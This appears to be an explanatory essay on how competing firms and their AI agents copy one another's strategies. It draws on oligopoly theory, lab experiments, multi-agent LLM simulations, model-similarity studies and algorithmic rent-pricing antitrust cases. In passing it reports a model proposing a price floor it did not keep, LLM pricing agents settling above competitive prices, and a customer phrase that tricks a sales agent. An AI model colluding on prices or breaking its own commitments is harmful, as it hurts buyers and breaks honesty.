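| 30 | $30 | $900 |
| 36 | $12 | $432 |
| 40 | $0 | $0 |

The three owners would do best together if each firm sold only 20 desks, but copying the leader won't lead them to do that. When all three sell 40, they earn nothing. If one firm cuts its sales to 36, the price rises to $4 and all three are better off, but that firm earns $144 while its rivals, still selling 40, earn $160 each. Its owner sees that its agent came last and goes back to 40.

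Customers would benefit because they get desks at cost, and competition law forbids the firms to agree on 20 each. Copying therefore harms only the owners here, but in other settings it harms everyone involved. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the result to shared resources, such as a fishery used by several fleets, and to contests in which rivals spend money to win the same prize.

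### Vega-Redondo's theorem

*The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) proves the general result for any number of firms that sell the same product and have identical costs. After each period, every firm sees what all the others sold and earned, and adopts the quantity that earned the most. With a small probability ε, a firm instead picks a quantity at random. As ε approaches zero, the market spends almost all its time with every firm selling the Walrasian quantity (40 in the desk market), at which the price equals the cost of making one more unit.

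The proof for three desk sellers is short. If one firm jumps to 40 while the other two sell q, the price is 120 − 40 − 2q, or 2(40 − q). The firm sells 40 − q more desks than each rival at that price, so it beats each of them by

2(40 − q)²

which is positive for every q below 40. If instead all three sell 40 and one drops to q, the price is 40 − q and that firm trails each rival by (40 − q)². One random experiment is therefore enough to bring the firms to 40 from any lower common quantity, but no single experiment can take them away from it. At least two firms would have to experiment at once. If each firm experiments one week in a hundred, a particular pair will do so together about one week in ten thousand.

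The result depends on firms having short memories. *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory* (Alós-Ferrer, 2001) finds that firms that remember at least one earlier period can settle at any quantity from the Nash equilibrium to the Walrasian one, which in the desk market is 30 to 40 desks. After one firm moves from 30 desks to 36, the best result that week is $864, but an owner who also has the previous week's figures can see that selling 30 earned $900.

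### Whom an owner watches

In 1998, the economist Karl Schlag proposed a more cautious way to copy. Under his rule, an owner looks at one other owner, never copies someone who did worse, and copies someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in their results.

The size of the difference matters when results depend partly on luck. Suppose a cautious agent earns $100 every week, while a reckless one earns $130 in six weeks out of ten and nothing in the other four, an average of $78. If owners always copy anyone who did better, an owner of a cautious agent who looks at a reckless one will switch 60% of the time, while an owner of a reckless agent who looks at a cautious one will switch only 40% of the time. The reckless agent spreads, although it earns less on average. Schlag's rule weights the chance of switching by the size of the difference, which gives 60% of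 $30, or $18, for switching to the reckless agent and 40% of $100, or $40, for switching to the cautious one. The cautious agent then spreads, and the gap between the two figures, $22, equals the difference in average earnings. The rule has to change if an owner can look at two others. Schlag (1999), in *Which One Should I Imitate?*, finds that the owner must then sometimes copy the second most successful.

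For markets like the desk sellers', Schlag's model predicts the Nash equilibrium of 30 desks each, and Vega-Redondo's predicts 40. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, show that the predictions differ because of whom the firms watch, not because Schlag's rule is more careful. Each firm watches its own competitors in Vega-Redondo's model, while in Schlag's it watches firms in the same position that compete elsewhere.

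Suppose three towns each have three desk sellers, all selling 30 desks. If a firm in one town moves to 36, it earns $864. Similar firms in the other towns still earn $900, so their owners see no reason to copy it. But if every firm is selling 40 and one cuts back to 30, it earns $300 while similar firms in the other towns earn nothing, so their owners cut back to 30 too.

Owners who watch both groups see conflicting results. The firm that cut back to 30 earned $300, while its local rivals, still selling 40, earned $400. Firms selling 40 in the other towns earned nothing. The owner of one of those local rivals therefore sees that selling 40 earned $200 on average and $400 at best. An owner who goes by averages will switch to 30, while one who goes by the best single result will stay at 40. Apesteguia and colleagues find that when owners go by averages, all firms can end up at 30 or all at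 36. When owners go by the best result, all firms can also end up at 40.

A furniture firm choosing an agent might therefore do better to copy a successful firm in a city 500 miles away than the shop across the road. The local shop may be ahead only because its agent lowers everyone else's profits, while the distant firm's profits show how well its agent does against competitors.

### What people do in the laboratory

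Apesteguia and colleagues tested these predictions on 162 people in Bonn in 2002. Each population of nine formed three markets with the same demand as the desk example, and a computer reshuffled the markets in each of 60 rounds. Participants chose among five options that stood for 20, 23, 30, 36 and 40 units, but the researchers didn't tell them how the options determined profits. After each round, some saw the choices and profits of the rivals in their own market, some saw those of their counterparts in the other two markets, and some saw both. The researchers also simulated players who copied the best result four times out of five and otherwise chose at random.

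| What participants saw | Average output of simulated copiers | Average output of people |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals in their own market | 37.7 | 33.0 |
| Both | 33.6 | 31.7 |
| Counterparts in other markets | 30.3 | 30.3 |

People's averages were in the predicted order, and the differences were statistically significant, but people who watched their rivals moved less than halfway from 30 to 40, partly because they didn't always copy. Between 58% and 73% of choices repeated something the participant had just seen someone do, themselves included. When people did this, they picked the most successful option at least three quarters of the time. About one participant in ten almost always copied the leader. The chance of copying rose with the gap in profits, as it does under Schlag's rule.

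Some participants understood what was happening but couldn't stop it. One wrote afterwards, "I attempted to reach AAA but my co-players liked to play E", where A was the option for 20 units and E was the option for 40.

Other laboratories have also linked seeing rivals' profits to fiercer competition. Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, pooled 18 published studies of markets with more than two sellers. On a scale where 0 is the Nash equilibrium and 1 is the output that maximises joint profit, markets in which sellers saw each rival's profit averaged −0.53, and the others averaged 0.00. In the desk market, that is the difference between selling about 35 desks each and selling 30. Sellers who saw rivals' profits usually saw each rival's choices too, which could explain some of the effect. In 71 studies of voluntary contributions to a shared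 fund, contributions were also lower when people saw what others earned, once the analysis allowed for how much each contribution returned to the giver.

### When one firm has a hidden advantage

Vega-Redondo's theorem assumes identical costs, which real owners rarely have. Suppose one of the three desk sellers owns its warehouse and saves the $50 a week that the others pay in rent. All three are selling 40 desks when it cuts back to 39. The price rises to $1, and the firm makes $89 including the rent it saves, while its rivals each make $40 from their desks. The rivals can see that its agent sells 39 desks and that it is doing best, but not that the warehouse is the reason, so they cut back to 39 too.

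The lucky firm can lead the others back down from 39, or up again, and they will follow each time. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2008) proves that the theorem fails with even a tiny difference in fixed costs, if firms can adjust their output in small enough steps. In the long run, every output level that the firms could share then occurs some of the time. In the paper's simulations, giving one firm a small advantage raised the profits from sales by more than 35%, because the market no longer stayed near the Walrasian quantity.

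People didn't behave this way in an experiment in which 45 students in London played in fixed groups of three for 60 rounds, choosing outputs from 20 to 40. In eight of the fifteen groups, one player received a bonus of 50 points per round, and nobody told the other two. Average output was 34.7 in those groups and 34.1 in the rest, which was not a significant difference. In both kinds of group, the most common choice was 40, and profits were about 40% below the Nash level.

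The researchers suggest that the participants may have been trying to beat one another rather than copy the best performer. A fixed bonus doesn't change which output beats a rival by the most, so players with that aim would end up at 40 with or without it. The experiment can't separate the two motives. Still, its results suggest that output can move towards 40 despite the kind of cost differences that exist between real owners, even where the theorem no longer applies.

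### What happens after a thousand rounds

Most of these experiments lasted 40 to 60 rounds, but the one in *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) lasted 1,200. The 72 students, in California, had four seconds per round and saw everyone's output and profit on a graph. Half played in pairs and half in threes, with new partners every 400 rounds. Demand was different from the desk market's, so the last three rows of the table give the benchmarks.

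| Rounds | Output, pairs | Profit, pairs | Output, threes | Profit, threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 4.54 | 23.7 | 3.46 | 16.5 |
| 1 to 400 | 3.17 | 35.5 | 3.11 | 18.7 |
| 401 to 800 | 0.57 | 63.1 | 2.74 | 21.2 |
| 801 to 1,200 | 0.28 | 68.5 | 2.08 | 26.7 |
| *Price equals cost* | 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| *Nash equilibrium* | 3 | 40 | 2.67 | 23.3 |
| *Highest joint profit* | 0.1 | 69 | 0.1 | 49 |

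The figures are medians for each player. For the first 50 rounds, the students competed as hard as those in earlier experiments. Output then began to fall, and it kept falling below the Nash equilibrium level. By the last 400 rounds, the typical pair was earning almost as much as a perfect cartel. Groups of three also reduced their output, but more slowly, and most never earned close to the maximum.

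The students had changed how they copied. In the first 50 rounds they moved towards the output of whichever player was selling the most, who was also earning the most. By the last 50 they moved towards the average output of the others, whatever it earned. They also tended to keep going in any direction that had just raised their own profit, and to turn back when it fell. In such a group, the others soon follow a player who cuts output, which raises everyone's profit, but they also follow a player who raises output, and that player's gain disappears. So the players can drift towards lower output, and punish anyone who raises it, without communicating. They didn't need to understand the market either. In a paid quiz afterwards, all 24 students who took it wrongly thought that selling more than the Nash quantity would raise their profit when the others were selling that quantity.

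These students played the first 50 rounds in under four minutes, while participants in earlier experiments took more than an hour, yet both groups behaved much the same. Their behavior apparently depended more on how many results they had seen than on how long they had to think. If so, agents that change their prices every few seconds could get through 1,200 rounds in a morning. An owner who compares configurations once a quarter would need more than twelve years to reach round 50, and could spend all of that time in the competitive phase. Buyers should prefer the slow owner, because the median price in the two-seller markets rose from 14 in the first 50 rounds to 107 in the last 400.

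More information about payoffs can make people cooperate less. In *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017) had 36 pairs in Berlin play a similar two-person contest for 600 rounds. Choices ranged from 0.1 (full cooperation) to 6, with the Nash equilibrium at 3. Everyone saw both players' choices and profits. Half of the pairs also saw a curve showing what each other possible choice would have earned them in the last round.

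| Rounds | Average choice without the curve | Average choice with the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 3.65 | 3.37 |
| 26 to 300 | 2.22 | 2.93 |
| 301 to 600 | 1.23 | 2.62 |

Players with the curve used it to find the best response to their opponent's last move. This quickly took them to the Nash equilibrium, and most stayed near it. Players without the curve started by copying the leader, did badly, and stopped copying. In the second half of the experiment, the median player earned €9.56 without the curve and €6.01 with it. Huck and colleagues think a rule that works tolerably is harder to abandon than one that is plainly failing.

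An AI agent that can estimate the profit from every price it might have charged is much like the players with the curve. On this evidence, its owner might avoid the worst of the competition but still miss most of the gains from restraint. A capable model could also reason further ahead than these players did. In the vending machine test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, which was a more direct route to restraint than any the students had, though the model didn't keep to it.

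### Copying a way of learning

Owners can also copy how a successful rival makes its decisions. In the desk market, one firm's agent might copy the best seller each week, while another's calculates the most profitable response to what the others sold the week before. If owners compare the two methods and adopt whichever has earned more, it isn't obvious which will spread.

*Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) shows that a calculating agent can take over even though it earns less than the copiers whenever both are in the same market. It earns less because it responds to their high output by cutting its own, which raises the price they receive. In one example, there are four firms, the price is 90 minus total output, and each firm's cost is half the square of its output. If all four copy whichever firm is doing best, each ends up selling 18 units and earning 162. If one firm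 starts to calculate instead, it cuts its output to 12 and earns 216, while the three copiers earn 270 each.

Ding and colleagues assume that owners judge a rule by its average profit since they adopted it. On that period's results alone, nobody would switch to calculating, because the copiers earned 270 and the newcomer earned 216. But the copiers had long been earning 162 per period, and even two earlier periods at 162 bring their average down to 198, below the newcomer's 216. The other firms may then start to calculate too, and all four move to the Nash equilibrium of 15 units, where each earns 337.5.

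The market can also return from 15 units per firm to 18. When all four firms are selling 15, an owner that switches to copying by mistake still sells 15 and earns the same as the others, so the others may drift into copying too. An experiment with a higher output can then start the rise to 18. If owners make mistakes about rules less often than about quantities, both states survive in the long run. If they make both kinds of mistake equally often, a market of copiers can settle on any common output from 0 to 60 in this example, including the 10 units each that would maximise joint profit.

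This is a theorem about a stylised market, and nobody has tested it on people or AI agents. It shows that which strategy wins depends heavily on the period over which owners compare results. Owners who compare quarterly results will copy whichever agent is beating its rivals now, while owners who compare longer records may copy an agent that leaves its owner better off.

### Five hundred users and their assistants

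Unlike the few sellers in oligopoly experiments, who can see one another, AI assistants may meet in large, anonymous crowds, such as the users of one overloaded online service. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who copy one another's assistants in such situations.

Each user has a model and an attitude. The models are Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all small and cheap. The attitude is either collective (expressed with words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial") or selfish ("self-interested" and "opportunistic", for example). Willis and colleagues asked each model to describe a strategy with the given attitude in plain English and then turn the description into a program. They collected 512 programs for every combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in all. The programs then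 played without further help from the models, which made such large groups feasible.

Every game lasts 20 rounds. In each round an agent either cooperates or doesn't, and it learns only how many of the others cooperated in the round before.

In the public goods game, each agent has one unit to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone. If all contribute, each gets 2 units, and if none do, each keeps 1. A contributor in a group of n gets back only 2/n of its own unit, which is half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 units in a group of 64.

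In the collective risk game, each agent again has one unit to keep or contribute, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. The group's total payoff is highest when exactly half contribute, since any further contribution is wasted.

In the common resource game, agents harvest something that grows back, such as a forest. A restrained agent takes half of its equal share of the forest, and a greedy one takes the whole share. If everyone is restrained, half of the forest is left and it regrows completely. If everyone is greedy in the first round, nothing is left for the other nineteen rounds.

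After a user has played four games, it looks at one other user at random and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

where πᵢ is the user's own score and πⱼ the other's, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how much the difference matters. The copier doesn't get the other user's program. It draws a new one from those that the same model wrote with the same attitude, much as a firm might rent a rival's model and give it similar instructions without seeing the rival's files. Users also change their model or attitude at random once in a while.

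In the main runs, β is 1, which makes the bias towards success mild. A user copies a peer with an equal score 50% of the time and a peer who scored 0.1 more 52.5% of the time. A user with the lowest possible score copies a peer with the highest 73% of the time. But small biases add up over the simulation's 2,000 generations. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff, on a scale from the worst possible total to the best.

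| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

The large groups scored 23%, slightly less than the 24% they would have scored if none of the 64 agents had ever contributed. This is possible because contributions in the collective risk game are wasted when the group falls short of the target. The total is lowest when the group falls just one contribution short.

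Every assistant in the simulation follows its user's instructions, and every user is more likely to copy people who are doing better. In the large groups, users still end up close to the worst possible result.

### Why small groups did better

Willis and colleagues think the likely reason is that chance creates some small groups made up entirely of collective agents. The users in these groups do very well, so other users copy them. If half of all users have collective agents, about one in sixteen groups of four will be entirely collective, while a group of 64 practically never will.

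One of their checks gives some reason to doubt this. Each user played 16 games between rounds of copying instead of four, which should have made lucky groupings matter less because they average out. But the results hardly changed. In groups of four, the share of collective users stayed at 40% in the public goods game and fell only from 56% to 54% in the common resource game.

Another explanation may be how the programs respond to other agents. The most typical collective program that Claude wrote for the public goods game always contributes if at least half of the others did so in the last round. Below half, it becomes less likely to contribute as the number of contributors falls. In a group of four, each agent is one of only three that every other agent observes, so one contribution can keep the others contributing. In a group of 64, each agent is one of 63, so its contribution has almost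 no effect on the others. A contributor in a small group also gets more of its own money back.

Results depended on the model as well as the attitude. Groups of only selfish Gemini agents still did well in the public goods game, because those agents often cooperated until the last round. Selfish GPT agents brought their groups close to the lowest possible total. When Willis and colleagues raised β to 4, so that users followed success more closely, the share of collective users in small groups playing the common resource game fell to 12%, yet welfare rose slightly, to 94%. Most users had switched to selfish Gemini agents, which manage a shared forest well when only four of them use it. In groups of 64, following success more closely lowered welfare to 1% in the public goods game and 8% in the common resource game. In the collective risk game, it left welfare at about the level where everyone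 free-rides.

Willis and colleagues say their results indicate where copying pushes a population, but aren't a forecast. In their setup, users have no brand loyalty, pay nothing to switch and care only about their scores. Agents choose between two actions and can't talk, recognise one another or revise their programs during a game. Larger models, or the same models with more time to reason, might also write better strategies. The researchers suggest that reputations, communication channels or limits on what agents may do could support cooperation in large groups, but they didn't test any of these.

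The simulated users also never stop copying the most successful, whereas Friedman's students stopped after about 50 rounds. Those students had only one or two partners and could see them respond when they held back. A user whose assistant shares a service with 63 anonymous others could hold back for years without knowing whether anyone had noticed.

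## Do copied strategies converge?

Copying can lead to uniformity or to a mixture. In the desk market, copying the leader brought every firm to the same 40 desks, but the users in Willis's simulation never settled on one kind of assistant. Agents can also become alike without any copying, so it helps to check why they are alike before attributing it to imitation.

### How agents come to behave alike

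Suppose the sales agents of three furniture firms all take 8% off orders of twenty desks or more. The firms may rent the same agent from one supplier, so that a single configuration does all the negotiating. Or one firm may have watched another and written its own instructions to get the same result, in which case different configurations behave alike. Or each firm may have noticed for itself that twenty desks fill a van, which makes each desk cheaper to deliver. In that case, the firms reached the same discount independently because it suits the problem they share, much as sharks and dolphins evolved fins separately.

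Shared details that serve no purpose are often the best clue that something was copied. Mapmakers used to draw a few streets that didn't exist, so that a rival who copied the map would copy the false streets too. If all three agents also misspell "mahogany", the size of a van can't explain the shared mistake.

| Evidence | Shared configuration | Copied behaviour | Independent discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
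| Pointless quirks | The same, even hidden ones | The same only where rivals can see them | Different |
| Timing | All agents change when the supplier updates them | The copier changes after a lag | No regular order |
| A firm that has never seen its rivals | Alike if it uses the same supplier | Different | Alike |
| Vans get bigger | All keep the old discount until the supplier acts | The copier may wait for the originator | Each firm changes its own discount |

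The cause of convergence matters most when something goes wrong. If a customer finds a phrase that makes one agent sell desks for a dollar, the phrase will probably work on every firm that shares the configuration, but it may not work on a firm that copied only the discount.

### When copying leaves a mixture

Copying tends to end in one strategy if that strategy still earns more than the others when almost everyone uses it. It can end in a mixture if each strategy earns more than the others when it is rare.

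A hypothetical town has 20 furniture firms and 1,000 office customers a month, each worth $100 in profit. Of these, 600 want a price at once and 400 want advice on laying out the room. Each firm sets up its agent for one kind of customer, and firms that choose the same kind split those customers equally.

| Firms with quick agents | Monthly profit of a quick firm | Monthly profit of an advising firm |
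|---|---|---|
| 5 | $12,000 | $2,667 |
| 12 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 16 | $3,750 | $10,000 |

With only five quick firms, the others have a good reason to copy them. Copying stops at twelve quick firms, because a thirteenth would earn $4,615 and a ninth advising firm would earn $4,444, both less than the $5,000 a firm earns by not switching.

If owners copy one another by Schlag's rule, in proportion to the difference in profit, the fraction x of quick firms changes at the rate

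dx/dt = k x(1 − x)(π_Q − π_A)

where π_Q and π_A are the profits of a quick and an advising firm, and k sets the speed. The term x(1 − x) reflects how often an owner looks at someone using the other strategy. Here π_Q is 3,000/x and π_A is 2,000/(1 − x), so the two are equal at x = 0.6. Below that point x rises, and above it x falls, which makes the mixture stable.

Hasty copying can eliminate the mixture of strategies. If all fifteen advising firms copy the five quick ones in the same month, every firm earns $3,000 and nobody serves the 400 customers who want advice. No advising firm is left to copy, so advising can return only if a firm tries it independently. That firm would earn $40,000 in its first month, and if everyone then copied it, the whole industry would switch to advising.

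Some strategies earn more as they become common. For example, an order format is more useful once most customers' agents can read it. Copying then leads owners to use the same format, but a head start may determine which format wins, so the winner may not be the better one.

Two strategies can also survive when all the firms are identical. Each of the 20 firms could run both kinds of agent, serving 30 customers who want a quick price and 20 who want advice.

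### Imitation in simulated markets

In *CompeteAI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Two agents each managed a restaurant in a virtual town, and other agents played the 50 customers, who had to eat at one of the two every day for 15 days. Each morning the managers saw their rival's menu, customer numbers and reviews from the day before. They could then change their own menu, hire a chef or advertise.

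Both imitation and differentiation occurred in all 15 runs. In one run, a restaurant began promoting local ingredients on day 2, and its rival did the same on day 4. The rival added a "Stars & Stripes Fusion Bowl" on day 5, and the first restaurant responded with an "American Fusion Bowl". Copying dishes made the menus more alike, but the restaurants also added new ones, and the menus' average similarity across all the runs stayed at about 36% throughout.

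The restaurants ran on the same model, so sharing the most expensive layer of a configuration evidently doesn't make owners behave identically. Copying didn't keep them equal. In six of the nine runs in which customers chose alone, one restaurant held more than 80% of the customers from day 5 to the end. Good reviews brought in more customers, who left more reviews. One restaurant dominated in this way in only one of the six runs in which most customers came as families, couples or other groups, which were more willing to try something new. The samples are small, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 may have been repeating business theories from its training data.

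More recent simulations have mostly studied prices and profits. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), a language model chose its output against a rival that always produced the Nash quantity of 150. The model tried various strategies and gradually settled near the same quantity. The paper attributes this to market feedback, which would mean the model found the quantity independently, but copying the rival would have produced the same result. When two language models competed, the price rose and then settled above the competitive level.

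Models facing the same problem don't always behave alike. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studied double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both propose prices. Human traders in these auctions usually approach the price at which supply equals demand. The language models did so less reliably, and their behaviour differed considerably between model families and between market roles.

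Profits can differ too. *Market-Bench* (2026) put 20 agents in one market for six rounds, and a few kept adding to their capital while most of the others struggled to break even. Six rounds leave little time for the losers to catch up by copying, so the result is better evidence about the early stage of a contest than about how it ends.

### Crowded trades

Investment research provides an unusually good record of what happens when others learn a winning strategy. In 2016 the finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 characteristics that academic papers had reported as predictors of share returns. Compared with the period each paper studied, portfolios built on these predictors earned on average 26% less after that period ended and 58% less after publication.

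McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on how much of the original profit was a statistical accident. They attribute the further 32 points to investors who learned of the strategies from the papers and copied them. A strategy that had earned 1% a month would therefore earn about 0.42% a month after publication. The returns didn't vanish, and they fell less among shares that were risky or hard to trade. This fits a mixture of strategies, in which investors stop copying when the remaining profit no longer covers the cost and the risk.

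Similar strategies can also make their owners lose money together. In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computers to pick shares lost heavily, although the American share market ended the week slightly up. The funds kept their holdings secret, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same general type, buying shares that had just done badly and selling those that had just done well. The simulated strategy lost almost 7% from Tuesday to Thursday and regained almost 6% on Friday.

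Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings in a hurry to raise cash. Those sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and some of those funds had to sell as well. Competition had made the danger worse. The simulated strategy's average daily return had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and funds had borrowed more to keep their profits up, which left them less able to keep their holdings through a loss.

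The funds could have become alike without copying each other's files, by reading the same research and analysing the same prices. Each fund's strategy may have looked safe on its own, because its past results couldn't show what would happen when the other funds sold.

### How alike are language models?

Owners who rent different models may still end up with similar agents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two models may agree on a correct answer only because it is right. Among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

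Sharing a developer raised agreement between models by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a basic design added 8 points on Hugging Face. But accurate models also made similar mistakes when they came from different developers and had different designs. On Helm, a rise of one standard deviation in a single model's accuracy went with about 5 more points of agreement.

The last result could mean that good models are converging, but it could also come from errors in the test. The Helm questions come from a set called MMLU, and in 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. When the official answer is wrong, good models may agree on the right one and be marked as if they had made the same mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors than of a poor model's.

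One pair of models shares enough wrong answers to suggest copying. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22% of the questions in common, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, or roughly four disagreements in 3,000 questions. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two. Independent discovery is very unlikely to explain so close a match, but a shared origin or a mix-up in the leaderboard's data could.

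Similarity between models can matter even when each owner chooses its own model. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model chosen at random. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the agreement may have been justified, because an unsuitable applicant should do badly with every employer. But an applicant whom the models misjudge can't avoid the mistake by applying elsewhere.

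Different models often give similar answers to open-ended questions, even though these have no single right answer that would explain the agreement. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for 50 answers to each of 100 such questions, and used software to score how close the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means essentially identical. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have learned from one another's outputs, but developers disclose too little about training to check either explanation.

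A later reanalysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, weakened this evidence without overturning it. Any two answers to the same question share a subject and often a format, and even answers with clearly different ideas scored above 0.8 in 20 to 32% of pairs. Pairs from the original study scored that high two or three times as often, so a real excess remains. Fifteen newer models also still compared time to a river in 80.5% of their answers, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

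They also object that Jiang and colleagues never collected human answers for comparison, and people may favor rivers in their answers too. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett that did compare models with people, and found that models' answers on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Schaeffer and colleagues reliably got more varied answers by changing the prompt. That finding may be more useful to an owner, because a firm that wants its agent to sound different from a rival's may be able to change the instructions and keep the same model.

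Family trees of AI models show the effects of both descent and common pressure. Many models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, are modified versions of others. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 21% of downloads went to fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular purpose, and another 16% to models that had gone through more general training. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced such relationships among 1.86 million models. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations.

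Models from the same family had more similar descriptions than models paired at random, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If the changes were random, each would be closer to the parent than to the other. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers tend to make the same changes, such as dropping languages other than English. Their data cover licences, languages and other labels that developers attach to a model, not how it behaves, so some of the similarity may come from developers filling in the same template.

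### Landlords with the same pricing software

Competing owners' strategies can also converge when they hire the same supplier. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that the software used competing landlords' private data, and that some of its features limited rent cuts or aligned rents between competitors. Landlords using the software did not need to monitor each other's rents, because RealPage already had data from all of them.

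Landlords who pool their data share more than a configuration. If two landlords run the same program, each using only their own figures, it will probably still recommend a lower rent for a half-empty building than for a full one. A program with both landlords' figures can recommend that each keep rents high because the other is doing so.

RealPage agreed in November 2025 to stop using competitors' private data when recommending rents, and to train its models only on private data at least a year old. It also agreed to remove or redesign the disputed features and accept a monitor. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

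Tenants had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in October. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the companies that settled deny wrongdoing and the court has not decided who was right. Other cases continued, and in September Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* reported further settlements in Washington, D.C.

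The remedies allow landlords to use the same program. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, which manages apartment buildings, would bar the company from using competitors' private data to set rents and from agreeing with other owners on which pricing product to use. But Willow Bridge could still use public data and license its own pricing software to others if the software followed the same rules.

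Two appeals courts have ruled in lawsuits about casino-hotels that used the same company's pricing software. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case about Las Vegas, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in April 2026. The Third Circuit revived a case about Atlantic City on July 29, 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) argues that the rulings differ because the allegations differed. The Atlantic City customers alleged that the software pooled the hotels' private data and that the hotels accepted its recommendations about 90% of the time. The Las Vegas customers had not alleged pooling, and by the time of the appeal they had dropped the claim that the hotels agreed with one another.

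In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) see a potential conflict that the Supreme Court may have to resolve. Arnold & Porter's reading seems more persuasive, because the Ninth Circuit wrote that sharing confidential data might change its analysis. Neither court decided whether the software raised prices.

The Atlantic City hotels adopted the software over 14 years, which the trial judge counted against the claim of a conspiracy. Ordinary copying also produces slow, staggered adoption, so adoption dates alone can't show whether the hotels had an agreement or just followed a successful competitor. The courts paid more attention to the data and to how closely the hotels followed the software's recommendations.

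Some states have gone further than federal law. Squire Patton Boggs' *State Legislation Increasingly Targets Pricing Technologies* describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that bans the use of common pricing algorithms as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The law also forbids firms from coercing others into adopting one. Foley's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) explains that a New York landlord can break the law by using coordinating software to set rents, even without an agreement with other landlords.

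Furniture firms that each decide to rent the same model, and keep their sales records to themselves, are therefore much safer under federal law than RealPage's customers were. That would probably be true even if their agents separately learned to keep prices high, as the two models in the simulated Cournot market did. Antitrust law mainly covers agreements and the exchange of private data, so it does little about strategies that become similar because the same strategy works for each firm.

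### Who still experiments?

Cheap copying discourages experiments, and in 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that it may then leave everyone no better off on average.

Suppose the right configuration earns a firm $1,000 a month and an outdated one earns nothing. The right configuration changes in one month out of five. A firm can always find the current one by spending $400 on experiments, which leaves it $600. Or it can copy, for free, whatever a randomly chosen firm used last month. If a fraction p of firms experiment, the chance q that a copier has the right configuration is given by

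q = 0.8[p + (1 − p)q]

because the firm it copies must have been right last month, and nothing must have changed since.

| Firms that experiment | Copier's chance of being right | Copier's average profit | Experimenter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | $286 | $600 |
| 37.5% | 60% | $600 | $600 |
| 80% | 76% | $762 | $600 |

Copying earns more than experimenting when most firms experiment, so it spreads. Once few firms experiment, copiers too often copy one another's outdated configurations, and experimenting earns more. The market settles with 37.5% of firms experimenting and every firm earning $600, the same as if copying were impossible.

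Copying looked better, at least for the copier, in a computer tournament that Luke Rendell and colleagues reported in 2010. The tournament had 104 entries and a €10,000 prize. In each round, a simulated individual could try to discover a new behaviour, observe what others were doing, or use a behaviour it already knew, and the rewards for each behaviour changed over time. The winning entry, *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by observing others and gave less weight to older information.

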